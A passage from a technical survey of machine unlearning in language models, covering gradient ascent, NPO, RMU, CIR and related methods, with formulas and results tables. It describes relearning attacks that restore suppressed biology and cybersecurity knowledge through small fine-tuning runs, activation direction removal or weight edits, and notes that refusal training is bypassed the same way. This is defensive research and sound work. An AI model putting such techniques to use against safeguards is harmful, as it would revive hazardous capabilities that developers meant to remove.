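| 3e-6 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
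| 5e-6 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 3e-5 | 0.05% | 2.1% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

Before relearning, all three models seem to have collapsed, and it is hard to tell from their accuracy that two of them will recover completely. The mean PCA distance does separate those two from the third. But the third model was broken rather than selectively unlearned, since its accuracy on the retain set was still only 1.8% after relearning.

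Xu and colleagues found one method that may produce lasting forgetting: GradDiff combined with WAGLE, a technique that selects which weights to update. It lowered forget accuracy to 37.8%, and fine-tuning on half of the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. In a second run, with stronger unlearning, fine-tuning on unrelated text raised it from 27.8% to 31.5%. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", but neither attack used the forget set, and in their main experiments 10% of the forget set was enough to restore performance. The first WAGLE model also had a mean PCA distance of 11.8, about the same as the gradient-ascent model that recovered fully from a forget accuracy of 9.1%. Its resistance may therefore reflect the weaker attack. Unlearning also lowered the two WAGLE models' retain accuracy by 9.6 and 14.1 points.

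These internal measures can indicate that forgetting is shallow, but they can't prove that the knowledge has been removed. Xu and colleagues limit their predictions to a fixed attack budget and data source.

### Whether cheap unlearning can be robust

Bruce Lee, first author on the distillation paper, has since said, speaking only for himself, that he suspects no method will make unlearning robust while using little compute, at least as long as networks remain as dense and hard to interpret as they are now.

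Lee thinks that training finds weights that help with prediction, and that the same weights support many behaviours at once, so capabilities aren't stored in separate parts that someone could cut out. In his view, removing a capability means rebuilding the structure it shares with others, which takes more compute the more structure is involved. A method that changes little leaves most of that structure in place, and the easiest way for fine-tuning to restore the capability is to reconnect that structure to the output. Lee thinks robust unlearning has to damage the network substantially and then repair it, though even heavy damage doesn't guarantee removal. He also accepts that low-compute suppression may be good enough against weaker attackers.

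Lee concedes that he has only consistent experimental support, and no formal argument, for the assumption that fine-tuning will always take that route. The oracle-matching experiment can't establish it either, because it changed the weights in only one way, by training on outputs.

The best reply to Lee is that a developer can edit the weights directly. Siddiqui and colleagues added random noise to every weight of their image classifier and then fine-tuned it on the retain set. In another method, they rewarded the network for moving away from its original weights. Both methods resisted relearning much better than earlier ones, and the team reports an advantage after one epoch of unlearning, compared with 300 of original training. The noise method follows Lee's recipe of damage and repair, so the dispute is mainly about how much compute is needed. Chen and colleagues' forget-retain pruning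 (FRP) is a more direct challenge to Lee, because it sets only selected weights to zero and still slows relearning in language models.

Neither result refutes Lee yet. The image classifiers that best resisted relearning also had the lowest test accuracy, and they had forgotten individual pictures rather than a capability. FRP did best on TOFU, where the facts had been learned only briefly, but it left much of a model's cybersecurity knowledge in place. To refute Lee, a method would have to make a model relearn a capability from pretraining as slowly as the filtered model learns it, keep the model's other abilities, and use a small fraction of the compute that pretraining takes.

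## Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

Gradient ascent updates the model to increase its loss on the forget set, in an attempt to undo what it learned from that data. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a later variant that does less damage to the rest of the model. Neither method trains the model to resist relearning during later fine-tuning.

### The losses

In the formulas below, x is a prompt and y is an answer to it from the forget set or the retain set. π_θ(y|x) is the probability the model being trained, with weights θ, assigns to the whole answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability the original model assigned to it. Training adjusts θ to minimize each loss.

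Gradient ascent uses the ordinary loss with its sign reversed:

L_GA = mean over the forget set of log π_θ(y|x)

GradDiff adds the ordinary loss on the retain set, multiplied by a weight λ ≥ 0:

L_GradDiff = L_GA − λ × mean over the retain set of log π_θ(y|x)

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, derived NPO from direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They dropped the preferred answer and treated every forget answer as a rejected one:

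L_NPO = (2/β) × mean over the forget set of log(1 + (π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^β)

The positive number β controls how quickly the method's updates shrink as an answer becomes less likely. Some papers call it the temperature, but Zhang and colleagues' term, inverse temperature, is more accurate. The NPO loss cannot fall below zero, whereas the gradient ascent loss has no lower limit. Developers usually add the retain term from GradDiff to NPO as well.

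SimNPO, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Simplicity Prevails*, leaves out the original model:

L_SimNPO = (2/β) × mean over the forget set of log(1 + e^γ × π_θ(y|x)^(β/|y|))

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, and γ ≥ 0 is an optional margin that Fan and colleagues normally set to zero. Dividing by |y| turns the probability of the whole answer into an average per token. Without this step, an answer can look partly forgotten just because it is long. For example, 20 tokens with a probability of 90% each have a joint probability of 12%.

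NPO turns into gradient ascent as β approaches zero. To see this, write R for log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), so that the ratio raised to the power β is e^(βR). For small β,

log(1 + e^(βR)) ≈ log 2 + βR/2 + β²R²/8

and multiplying by 2/β gives, for each example,

(2/β) log 2 + R + βR²/4

The first term doesn't depend on the weights, so it has no effect on training, and the last term vanishes as β shrinks. The remaining term, R, is the gradient ascent loss, log π_θ(y|x), minus a constant.

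### Why ascent can wreck a model

In ordinary training, the push on an answer shrinks as the model learns it. If p is the answer's probability, the gradient of log p with respect to the answer's score is 1 − p, which is 0.1 when p is 90%. Gradient ascent uses the same gradient with the sign reversed, so the push is close to its maximum size of 1 when the answer is almost gone. Lowering a probability from one in a thousand to one in a million makes no practical difference to what the model writes, but it lowers the loss by another 6.9, so the method keeps changing the weights. The model also uses those weights for other text, so the rest of its output gets worse.

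Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. For a simple classifier with nearly unrelated forget examples, they prove that the model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but roughly in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. Between steps 100 and 10,000, the distance grows a hundredfold under gradient ascent and about doubles under NPO.

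They saw the same difference in Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. They measured forget quality, the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's answers with those of a model trained only on the authors to be kept, and counted anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When they removed 1% of the authors, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth step, with or without a retain term, and then declined sharply. When they removed 5% or 10%, its forget quality never reached 0.05. A developer could stop early, but the best step to stop at varied without a clear pattern. Collapsed models wrote repeated words or gibberish, so this failure is easy to see.

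NPO avoids most of the collapse by multiplying each example's ascent gradient by a weight:

W = 2 × π_θ(y|x)^β / (π_θ(y|x)^β + π_ref(y|x)^β)

Suppose that the original model gave two forget answers a probability of 50% each. Partway through unlearning, one still has 40% and the other has fallen to 0.05%. Their weights depend on β:

| β | Answer still at 40% | Answer down to 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.002 |
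| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 1 |

With β at 1, for example, the forgotten answer's weight is 2 × 0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.5), or 0.002, and NPO pushes about 445 times harder on the remembered answer. With β at 0.01, the two weights are nearly equal, and NPO behaves much like gradient ascent.

The weight gives no protection at the start, when the model in training is still identical to the original and W equals 1 for every example. Fan and colleagues blame this for a large early loss of general ability. They also found that NPO unlearned short answers less well than long ones, with a forget quality of 0.58 for the shorter half of the forget set and 0.81 for the longer half. SimNPO's weight includes a factor of 1/|y|, which directs more of the early training to short answers. The table shows their averages over five runs when they removed 5% of TOFU's authors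 from the same Llama model:

| Model | Forget quality | General ability | Probability of correct answers about retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Trained only on retained authors | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | below 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | below 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

After NPO, the probability of correct answers about the invented authors the model was supposed to remember fell by almost half. The damage looks small in the general score because that score also averages in questions about real authors and world facts, where the model did well.

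The weight on the retain term matters as much as β. When Zhang and colleagues removed 10% of the authors, forget quality improved as they raised that weight from 0 to 2 and dropped when they raised it to 5. Removing half took a weight of 5, and removing 90% took 12.

None of these scores measures how easily the knowledge comes back. NPO's weighting may even make relearning easier, because once an answer is improbable, the method stops lowering its probability and leaves any underlying features intact. Fan and colleagues ran a relearning attack on their models, training them for three epochs on 20% of the forget set (40 questions and answers). SimNPO's forget quality started higher than NPO's and fell more slowly, particularly when the attack used the shortest answers. This is a small attack, and forget quality measures resemblance to a retrained model rather than the number of facts recovered.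 Chen and colleagues' longer attack, described earlier, largely undid NPO's unlearning.

### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

TOFU tests only knowledge from a short round of fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger also tested knowledge from pretraining, and their results are the main reason to doubt that gradient ascent removes it.

They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, and the training data had reflected this, a model that had truly unlearned the date should end up with weights that are not predictably different. In mathematical terms, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero. Nobody can measure this directly in a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with the attack described earlier, in which the attacker trains on some of the unlearned facts and takes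 a test on the others. They used four sets of questions:

- Years: major events of the 20th century and the years in which they happened
- MMLU: questions grouped into ten subject areas that share little information, with five of the areas serving as the retain set
- WMDP-Deduped: 785 questions on biology and cybersecurity, which remained after they filtered out near-duplicates and questions that test a skill
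- Random Birthdays: randomly generated names and years of birth, which they first taught to the model by fine-tuning

The main experiments tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: GradDiff (which includes plain gradient ascent as the case λ = 0), RMU, and a method that trains the model on incorrect answers. Deeb and Roger wrote the unlearning text as plain sentences but ran the attack and the test as multiple-choice questions, so that a method could not succeed just by blocking one format. The attacker trained the model on 628 questions for up to six epochs and tested it on 157 others. The researchers kept the best learning rate and averaged the results over two such splits, which leaves a sampling error of at most about 5.5 percentage points.

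For all three sets of pretraining facts, every method had a recovery rate above 88%, even though the attacker never trained on the tested facts. These models had lost no more than 5% of their retain accuracy, but much stronger unlearning did not solve the problem either. The recovery rate includes lucky guesses, so if the original model scored 65%, a rate of 88% would mean that the attacked model had about 80% of the original's lead over guessing. Some of the knowledge may therefore have been removed, but most of it was only hidden.

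On the birthdays, by contrast, the recovery rate was below 35% after GradDiff or training on incorrect answers, though it was still high after RMU. The attacked models with the low recovery rates must therefore have scored below 35%, close to the 31.2% that a model never trained on the birthdays scored after the same attack. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which further training can reverse. They had only one dataset of this kind, so their explanation is a conjecture.

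An earlier preprint reported that the attack did recover the birthdays, but its dataset mistakenly repeated some names with different birth years. Deeb and Roger found the error after a reviewer asked about duplicates, and when they replaced the repeated names, most of the recovery after GradDiff disappeared.

The low recovery could also mean that the birthdays were still in the model but this attack couldn't recover them. To test that, the researchers built a model in which the birthdays were hidden but certain to be present. They trained only the first half of the layers on the birthdays until the model scored 98%, then froze those layers and applied GradDiff to the second half. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, while accuracy on other birthdays stayed at 82%. The attack quickly raised forget-set accuracy back to 83%. Since it can recover birthdays hidden in this way, it is more likely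 that GradDiff removed them in the main experiment. The attack could still fail to recover facts if a method hid each one in a different part of the network.

Deeb and Roger did not test NPO, so their 88% figure does not measure it. Their results do undermine evidence from TOFU about any of these methods, because GradDiff seemed to remove only the kind of knowledge that TOFU uses.

An attacker may not need many of the forgotten facts to revive unlearned knowledge. In an ICLR 2025 study of targeted relearning, Hu, Fu and colleagues revived it with a small part of the forget set or with text only loosely related to it. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, cite a more recent example, in which a model was fine-tuned on questions about other fictional authors that shared only their structure with the forgotten questions. This brought back names the model had stopped producing.

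### Reapplying a stored update

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) presents K-FADE, a method that lets a company hosting a model repeat unlearning with little compute after each customer's fine-tuning. K-FADE also raises the loss on the forget set, but the direction of each step depends partly on the retain set.

If δ is a small change in the weights, its effect on the model's outputs for the retain set is approximately

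KL divergence ≈ ½ δᵀGδ

The matrix G, called the Gauss-Newton Hessian, describes how sensitive those outputs are to every weight and every pair of weights. For a fixed amount of divergence, the change that raises the forget loss most is proportional to G⁻¹ times the gradient of that loss. Each step is therefore

new weights = old weights + η × G⁻¹ × gradient of the forget loss

where η sets the size of the step. Suppose that two weights have the same forget gradient and do not interact, but the retain outputs are 100 times as sensitive to one of them in G. The update moves that weight only a hundredth as far. GradDiff has to discover such differences over many steps, from small batches of retain text.

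For a model with 7 billion weights, G would have 49 quintillion entries. K-FADE therefore approximates G with K-FAC, which breaks the matrix into much smaller pieces. K-FADE also adds a small constant to keep the inversion stable. McKinney and colleagues report that a few steps are enough, and that on TOFU a single step improved on earlier methods in forget quality and general ability.

Fine-tuning on various datasets still weakened the unlearning, so K-FADE is not robust in the usual sense. However, the developer can store K-FADE's update to the weights, let a customer fine-tune the model, and then add the update again before serving the model, without rerunning the unlearning. McKinney and colleagues found that the stored update often transferred to the fine-tuned model, and that it consistently worked better than stored updates from other methods.

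Reapplying the update can fail, so the company has to test each customer's model afterward. One likely reason for failure is that K-FADE computed G at the old weights, and its approximation is reliable only for small changes. Like any repeated unlearning, the procedure doesn't protect published weights.

### Rehearsing the attack before release

Update-matched unlearning (UMU), the method in *Not All Change Is Damage*, tries to protect weights that leave the developer's control. It starts from a model already treated with GradDiff, NPO or another unlearning method. In each round, the developer fine-tunes a temporary copy on forgotten answers for 20 steps and records how its weights changed after 5, 10 and 20 steps. The developer then adds these changes to the model and trains a small LoRA defence to keep the answers suppressed despite them. After 100 rounds, the developer merges the defence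 into the weights.

Training of this kind can produce a model that resists all learning, which would look like robustness in a relearning test. Earlier defences protect general ability by checking it on a model that has not received the simulated attack, and Li, Tao and colleagues trace part of the problem to this method. If the defended model must match its old outputs after an attack, the loss also penalizes ordinary learning. UMU instead applies the recorded change to a frozen reference copy and trains the defended model to match that copy on the retain set. The developer also tests the last five versions briefly on a new task and chooses one based on the results.

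The comparison supports this design. With GradDiff on TOFU, forget scores after an attack were about the same with an unchanged reference (23.9) as with UMU (25.0). When both models then learned to classify news articles, the one with the unchanged reference reached 78.9% accuracy and UMU reached 85.2%. GradDiff alone reached 82.0%.

The next table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B on TOFU and on FaithUn, a benchmark of facts about real people that models learned in pretraining. The attacker either trains the model on 10% or 30% of the available forget examples and tests it on the rest, or trains it on 1,000 everyday instructions that contain none of the forgotten facts. The TOFU score measures overlap with the true answer, and answers matched to the wrong questions score about 20. The FaithUn score is multiple-choice accuracy.

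| Benchmark and method | After 10% of examples | After 30% of examples | After everyday instructions | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, GradDiff | 45.4 | 51.7 | 21.0 | 89.4 |
| TOFU, GradDiff + UMU | 25.0 | 31.0 | 19.1 | 92.9 |
| TOFU, NPO | 18.2 | 17.2 | 18.5 | 87.3 |
| TOFU, NPO + UMU | 15.1 | 15.4 | 14.9 | 89.6 |
| FaithUn, GradDiff | 48.1 | 54.8 | 33.3 | 81.0 |
| FaithUn, GradDiff + UMU | 11.1 | 13.6 | 9.9 | 88.0 |
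| FaithUn, NPO | 8.5 | 9.8 | 8.2 | 56.3 |
| FaithUn, NPO + UMU | 4.5 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 61.4 |

UMU greatly reduces recovery for GradDiff on both benchmarks. NPO recovers so little without UMU that adding it reduces recovery by only about 3 points on average. The paper's abstract gives an average reduction of 30.4 points across all four base methods, but the detailed results match that figure only when NPO is excluded.

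NPO may be less resistant than this table suggests. The TOFU task has only 40 forget examples, so the smaller attack uses about four, far fewer than Chen and colleagues used. On FaithUn, NPO lowered retained knowledge from 89.2 to 56.3, so part of its resistance may be general damage to the model. Both the GradDiff and NPO models scored 0% on FaithUn before the attack. Unless they had stopped giving valid answers, a score so far below chance suggests that they kept some of the knowledge. The same applies to the very low scores after the attack, with or without UMU.

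Li, Tao and colleagues repeated the TOFU tests on Qwen3-4B, a model from a different family. The twelve forget scores for NPO, NPO with SAM and NPO with UMU, measured before and after the attacks, are each exactly 0.68 points higher than the corresponding Llama scores. Separate experiments on two models would be very unlikely to produce that pattern. Until someone explains it, the Qwen figures for NPO should not count as independent confirmation.

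UMU rehearses with LoRA, so an attacker who trains every weight might get around it. Li, Tao and colleagues tested this on TOFU with Llama-3.2-3B, running a new attack against each released model. UMU lowered recovery after GradDiff, NPO, RMU and KLUE (which confines unlearning to selected neurons), whether the attacker used forget examples or everyday instructions. Recovery still rose when the attacker had 30% of the forget examples instead of 10%. The test is encouraging, but it covers only one small model and facts learned through fine-tuning. There is no equivalent result for facts from pretraining.

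### When these methods are enough

If a company hosts a model and lets nobody fine-tune it, a relearning attack is impossible, and NPO or SimNPO with a retain term may be enough. Plain gradient ascent is still a poor choice because of the damage it does. The company also has to check that unusual prompts don't bring out the knowledge. If customers can fine-tune the model, the company can reapply a stored K-FADE update after each fine-tuning and test the result. GradDiff is also a reasonable candidate for deleting facts that the company added by fine-tuning, such as customer records, provided that the attack on held-out facts confirms the deletion.

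For models with published weights, no method in this family has withstood a long attempt to recover knowledge learned in pretraining. UMU may stop an attacker who has only a few examples and trains briefly, and that protection is worth having when it adds about half an hour of training on one graphics card. But UMU is not a good enough reason to release a model that would be dangerous if it regained the knowledge.

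## Representation misdirection and its successors

In gradient ascent and NPO, the loss depends on the model's output. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) instead disrupts the activations partway through the network so that later layers cannot use them. Li and colleagues introduced RMU in 2024 alongside the WMDP questions, and it remains a common baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, presents a method that scores lower than RMU on WMDP and slightly higher on MMLU.

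### The RMU loss

The developer first picks a layer ℓ and draws a random vector u with entries between 0 and 1, then scales it to length 1. u stays fixed throughout training. In the formulas below, h(t) is layer ℓ's activation for token t in the model being trained, and h₀(t) is the same token's activation at that layer in a frozen copy of the original model.

L_forget = mean over forget tokens of ‖h(t) − c × u‖²

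L_retain = mean over retain tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

L_RMU = L_forget + α × L_retain

The constant c sets the length of the target vector, and α sets how strongly the method protects ordinary text. One update works as follows:

1. The training program takes a batch of forget text and a batch of retain text.
2. It runs the forget text through the model as far as layer ℓ and measures how far each activation is from c × u.
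3. It runs the retain text through the model and the frozen copy, and measures how far apart their activations are at layer ℓ.
4. It adds the two losses, multiplying the second by α, and computes the gradient.
5. It changes the weights in layers ℓ − 2, ℓ − 1 and ℓ, and leaves all the others alone.

To remove two subjects, the developer alternates between them, with one update on biology and the next on cybersecurity.

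The gradient of the forget loss with respect to an activation is proportional to h(t) − c × u, so it shrinks as the activation nears its target, c × u. Gradient ascent has no such stopping point, which probably helps explain why RMU does less damage to other abilities. The target vector is also made long because Li and colleagues found that enlarging the activations in early layers makes them hard for later layers to process.

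Li and colleagues first collected harmless biology and computing texts as the retain set, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia text, because the related texts retaught the model some of what it was meant to unlearn. Using Wikipedia leaves neighbouring subjects unprotected, which may be one reason for the damage to virology described earlier.

RMU also worked on larger models. It lowered Yi-34B's WMDP-Bio score from 75.3% to 30.7% and its MMLU score from 72.6% to 70.6%. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, identified the right answers only slightly more often than chance. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that the model was not merely declining to answer.

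### Circuit breaking, RepNoise and ELM

Three related methods change what happens to the forget text. Circuit breaking has no fixed target. As Sondej and Yang (2025) explain in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, it minimizes the cosine similarity between each token's new activation and its original one, and stops when they are at right angles:

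L_circuit = mean over forget tokens of max(0, cos(h(t), h₀(t)))

RepNoise (representation noising) combines gradient ascent with a loss that makes activations on harmful text resemble random noise, whereas RMU makes them all point the same way.

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, return to the model's output with Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). They put two descriptions in front of each forget text, one attributing it to an expert on the topic and the other to a novice, and use the difference to set a new target for each next token:

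target probability ∝ original probability × (probability given novice / probability given expert)^η

Suppose a token has a 40% probability that rises to 60% after the expert description and falls to 10% after the novice one. With η at 1, its target is 40% × 10/60, or about 7% before rescaling. ELM trains LoRA matrices in the early layers to match these targets. It also uses a retain loss and, for small models, a loss that keeps the text fluent.

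Gandikota and colleagues compared three of the methods on Zephyr-7B. The last column shows how poorly a second language model predicted each model's writing on the forget topic, so a lower figure means more fluent text.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| RMU | 30.5% | 57.5% | 24.8 |
| RepNoise | 29.7% | 53.3% | 25.0 |
| ELM | 29.7% | 56.6% | 10.9 |

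The perplexity figures reflect the gibberish that an RMU model writes when a prompt touches the forget topic. RMU's settings may not carry over from one model to another. On Llama-3-8B, Gandikota and colleagues' RMU run left the biology score at 49.4% while lowering MMLU from 62.1% to 40.1%. All these results precede any fine-tuning. A later section compares how many fine-tuning steps RMU, RepNoise and ELM withstand.

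### How little fine-tuning RMU withstands

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, asked whether unlearning protects a model better than ordinary safety training, which teaches it to refuse. They took the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B and trained two other versions from the original model. They trained one with NPO and used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the other to refuse questions on the hazardous topics. They then fine-tuned all three with LoRA on very small amounts of text. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio.

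| WMDP-Bio score | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After 5 examples from the forget set | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| After 10 examples from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

Feng and colleagues cite the first RMU result, which used five examples from the forget set itself. The result with ten retain-set examples is better evidence of suppression, because those examples contain nothing about the hazardous topics yet restored 93% of the original model's lead over guessing. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered completely.

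Łucki and colleagues also restored the RMU model's score to 64.7% without changing any weights, by removing one direction from the output of each layer while the model was running. The linear probe had therefore failed to detect knowledge that the model still fully retained.

They conclude that existing unlearning methods are no different from safety training, since both mainly hide knowledge. The RMU model even recovered more of that knowledge than the refusal-trained model did in both tests. NPO held up better than either. It also lowered the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, but the refusal-trained model's score fell further, so general damage doesn't fully explain NPO's advantage.

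### Whether editing too few layers is to blame

A common explanation for RMU's weakness is that it changes only three layers, while an attacker can train every layer in the model. The layers before the edit still compute the same features, and the layers after it can still use them. The attacker only has to undo the disturbance in between or bypass it.

The evidence supports the first half of this account. Removing one direction per layer could not have restored the full score if the rest of the network had been damaged. Łucki and colleagues located the weights most responsible for the lost score, which made up only 0.9% of the model. Setting these weights to zero raised the score to 54.0%.

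However, training the whole network did not solve the problem in Lee and colleagues' oracle-matching experiment, where the loss acted on the output and could reach every layer. This suggests that the number of layers is not the main problem.

Edits to a few layers can also last. Sondej and Yang applied three methods to different blocks of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, then ran a fine-tuning attack on each edited model. The table gives the scores on WMDP's cybersecurity questions after the attack. The second and third methods use Sondej and Yang's own technique, CIR, which changes the content of each update.

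| Layers edited | 0–6 | 6–12 | 12–18 | 18–24 | 24–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking | 55.2% | 57.2% | 57.3% | 56.5% | 57.0% |
| Circuit breaking with CIR | 51.0% | 43.7% | 52.3% | 52.9% | 51.4% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 47.4% | 37.4% | 44.5% | 48.2% | 41.0% |

Within layers 6 to 12, the choice of method changes the result by about 20 points. For the best method, moving the edit to other layers changes it by at most 11. Sondej and Yang stopped each run once it had slightly damaged general performance, and circuit breaking may have unlearned little by then, so the first row calls for some caution. The last row still shows that an edit confined to a few layers can resist an attack much better than RMU does. Editing few layers seems to make recovery easy, but it doesn't fully explain why recovery is easy.

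### Collapsing irrelevant representations

Sondej and Yang attribute the failure to what each update changes. Training can make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" by weakening that specific fact, but also by weakening the model's general concept of a capital. In a small Llama model, the update for that sentence weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much as it weakened the fact about France. An attacker who trains the model on other capitals would repair the shared part and so help restore the fact about Paris.

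Collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR) tries to leave the shared part alone. In a linear layer, the weight update for a token is the product of two vectors: the activation entering the layer and the gradient at its output. CIR removes from each vector whatever is common across the forget text. For an activation a, with average direction m and main directions of variation p₁ to p₂₄,

a′ = a − (a · m)m

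filtered activation = a′ − Σ (a′ · pᵢ)pᵢ

It filters the gradient in the same way, with 36 directions, and multiplies the two results to get the update. The developer recomputes these directions after every epoch. Any number of directions between 12 and 48 worked about equally well for both vectors.

Sondej and Yang pair CIR with a new loss, MLP breaking, which acts on each layer's feed-forward network (MLP), where they believe models store most facts. The loss reduces the dot product between new and original MLP outputs to zero. They use the dot product instead of circuit breaking's cosine similarity because training can lower cosine similarity by adding a large random vector, which leaves the original signal in place and harms the model.

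They unlearned facts from 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions, using three short sentences per question. Following Deeb and Roger, they then attacked the model by training it for 100 epochs on 80% of the facts and testing it on the rest. They report that CIR reduced the score after the attack 80 times as much as circuit breaking on biology, and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. They stopped CIR when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but allowed circuit breaking to continue until it had risen by 3%. Unlearning took under three seconds of computing time per fact.

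The ratios are less informative than they seem, and the absolute scores are easier to judge. A model that starts near 64% can lose only about 39 points before it reaches chance, so a ratio of 80 means circuit breaking's lasting effect was about half a point or less. Without any retain training, CIR left the model at 51% on biology and 41% on cybersecurity after the attack.

In 50 runs, Sondej and Yang found that the attack reversed only the unlearning that happened after the retain loss had risen by 0.1%. They chose that threshold by trial and error, taking the highest value at which the pattern held, so it needs testing on other models before a developer relies on it.

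CIR also solves an easier problem than RMU. Li and colleagues kept the test questions out of RMU's training, whereas Sondej and Yang trained CIR on sentences that restate the facts in the test. A developer would need a list of such sentences for a whole field. Sondej and Yang say that building one would take a great deal of expert work and that publishing it would be dangerous. The list might also have to cover several languages, because the update for the English sentence about Paris barely affected the same fact in Portuguese.

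### Dominant and minor components

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, from May 2026, gives a mathematical account of why shared representations recover first. It applies principal component analysis to the MLP activations of Llama-3.1-8B on forget text. This yields directions v₁, v₂ and so on, ordered from largest to smallest by σₖ², the variance of the activations along vₖ. The first few directions, called the dominant components, account for most of the variance, and the rest are called minor components.

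For each direction, the paper measures how much of the change from unlearning the attack reverses. With hₒ, hᵤ and hᵣ as the activations before unlearning, after it and after relearning,

recovery ratioₖ = ((hᵤ − hᵣ) · vₖ) / ((hᵤ − hₒ) · vₖ)

A recovery ratio of 100% means full reversal. Unlearning mainly changed the dominant components, whose recovery ratios were often above 90%. The minor components changed little and recovered less. This pattern held for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and MLP breaking, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

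Two theorems derive this pattern. The first states that the average squared change from unlearning along direction k is proportional to σₖ², plus a small noise term. The second gives the recovery after T steps of the attack, where a is a positive constant:

recovery ratioₖ ≈ 1 − e^(−a × σₖ² × T)

If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, an attack that has reversed 90% of the change along the first will have reversed only about 2% along the second. Reaching 90% along the second takes 100 times as many steps. According to a further argument in the paper, minor components may never recover, because they carry details specific to each example, and these details cancel out when the attacker trains on other examples. That argument doesn't apply to an attacker who has the forgotten facts.

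The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- The weights stay close enough to their starting values for the network to behave almost linearly, and an update from one token moves every other token's activation in the same way. This is exact only for infinitely wide networks.
- The push from the loss varies along the same main directions as the activations do.
- The attacker's text has the same dominant components as the forget text, and the attack pulls activations back toward their original values.

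The second assumption is doubtful for RMU because the proof treats RMU's target as small random noise, while Li and colleagues chose a fixed vector long enough to enlarge the activations. The theorems are best read as a plausible explanation of the measurements, which have to be judged without relying on the proof.

### Minor component unlearning

The repair, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the loss:

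P(h) = h − Σ (h · vₖ)vₖ

The sum covers K directions, which are the average activation and the K − 1 strongest components. RMU with MCU minimizes ‖P(h(t)) − c × u‖², and MLP breaking with MCU uses the dot product of the projected outputs. Training can no longer lower the loss by changing the dominant components, so it has to change the minor ones. A developer can use CIR and MCU together, because CIR filters the weight update and MCU filters the loss.

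The attack again follows Deeb and Roger, with 100 epochs on WMDP and 30 on their Years questions. The table shows forget scores before and after the attack, and MMLU scores before it. The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity, 64.0% on biology and 65.1% on MMLU.

| Method | Cyber: before → after | MMLU | Biology: before → after | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 52.8 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 45.5 |
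| RMU + MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 49.3 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 46.5 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 → 50.5 | 64.1 | 27.9 → 47.6 | 63.7 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 → 43.3 | 64.7 | 32.2 → 39.5 | 63.5 |
| MLP breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 61.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 58.7 |
| MLP breaking + MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 60.4 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 60.3 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 65.0 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 64.8 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 64.7 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 64.5 |

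These results are an outside test of CIR, and they support it. With MLP breaking, CIR lowered the score after the attack by 19 points on cybersecurity and 29 on biology, with almost no loss on MMLU. CIR helped RMU much less, so the choice of loss also matters. The test used Sondej and Yang's questions and a very similar attack, so it doesn't show how CIR would do under a different attack.

On its own, MCU gained only 0.7 to 3.8 points on WMDP, although it lowered RMU's score on Years from 64.3% to 54.9%. Added to CIR, it gained another 3 to 8 points on WMDP. This dependence on CIR suggests that changing dominant components are not the whole problem.

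A control experiment supports the theory more directly. Removing the same number of mid-ranked or random directions, instead of the dominant ones, left the cybersecurity score after the attack at about 37%, no better than CIR without MCU. But removing the strongest components without treating the average activation separately raised the biology score to 35.4%. That is worse than leaving MCU out, which the theorems don't predict.

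The paper also tests an attack in which someone with the original model trains the unlearned one to reproduce the original's activations. CIR with MCU scored 28.7% on cybersecurity and 28.0% on biology after this attack, compared with 35.8% and 31.8% for CIR alone. On Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, adding MCU lowered WMDP scores after the ordinary attack by 5 to 9 points.

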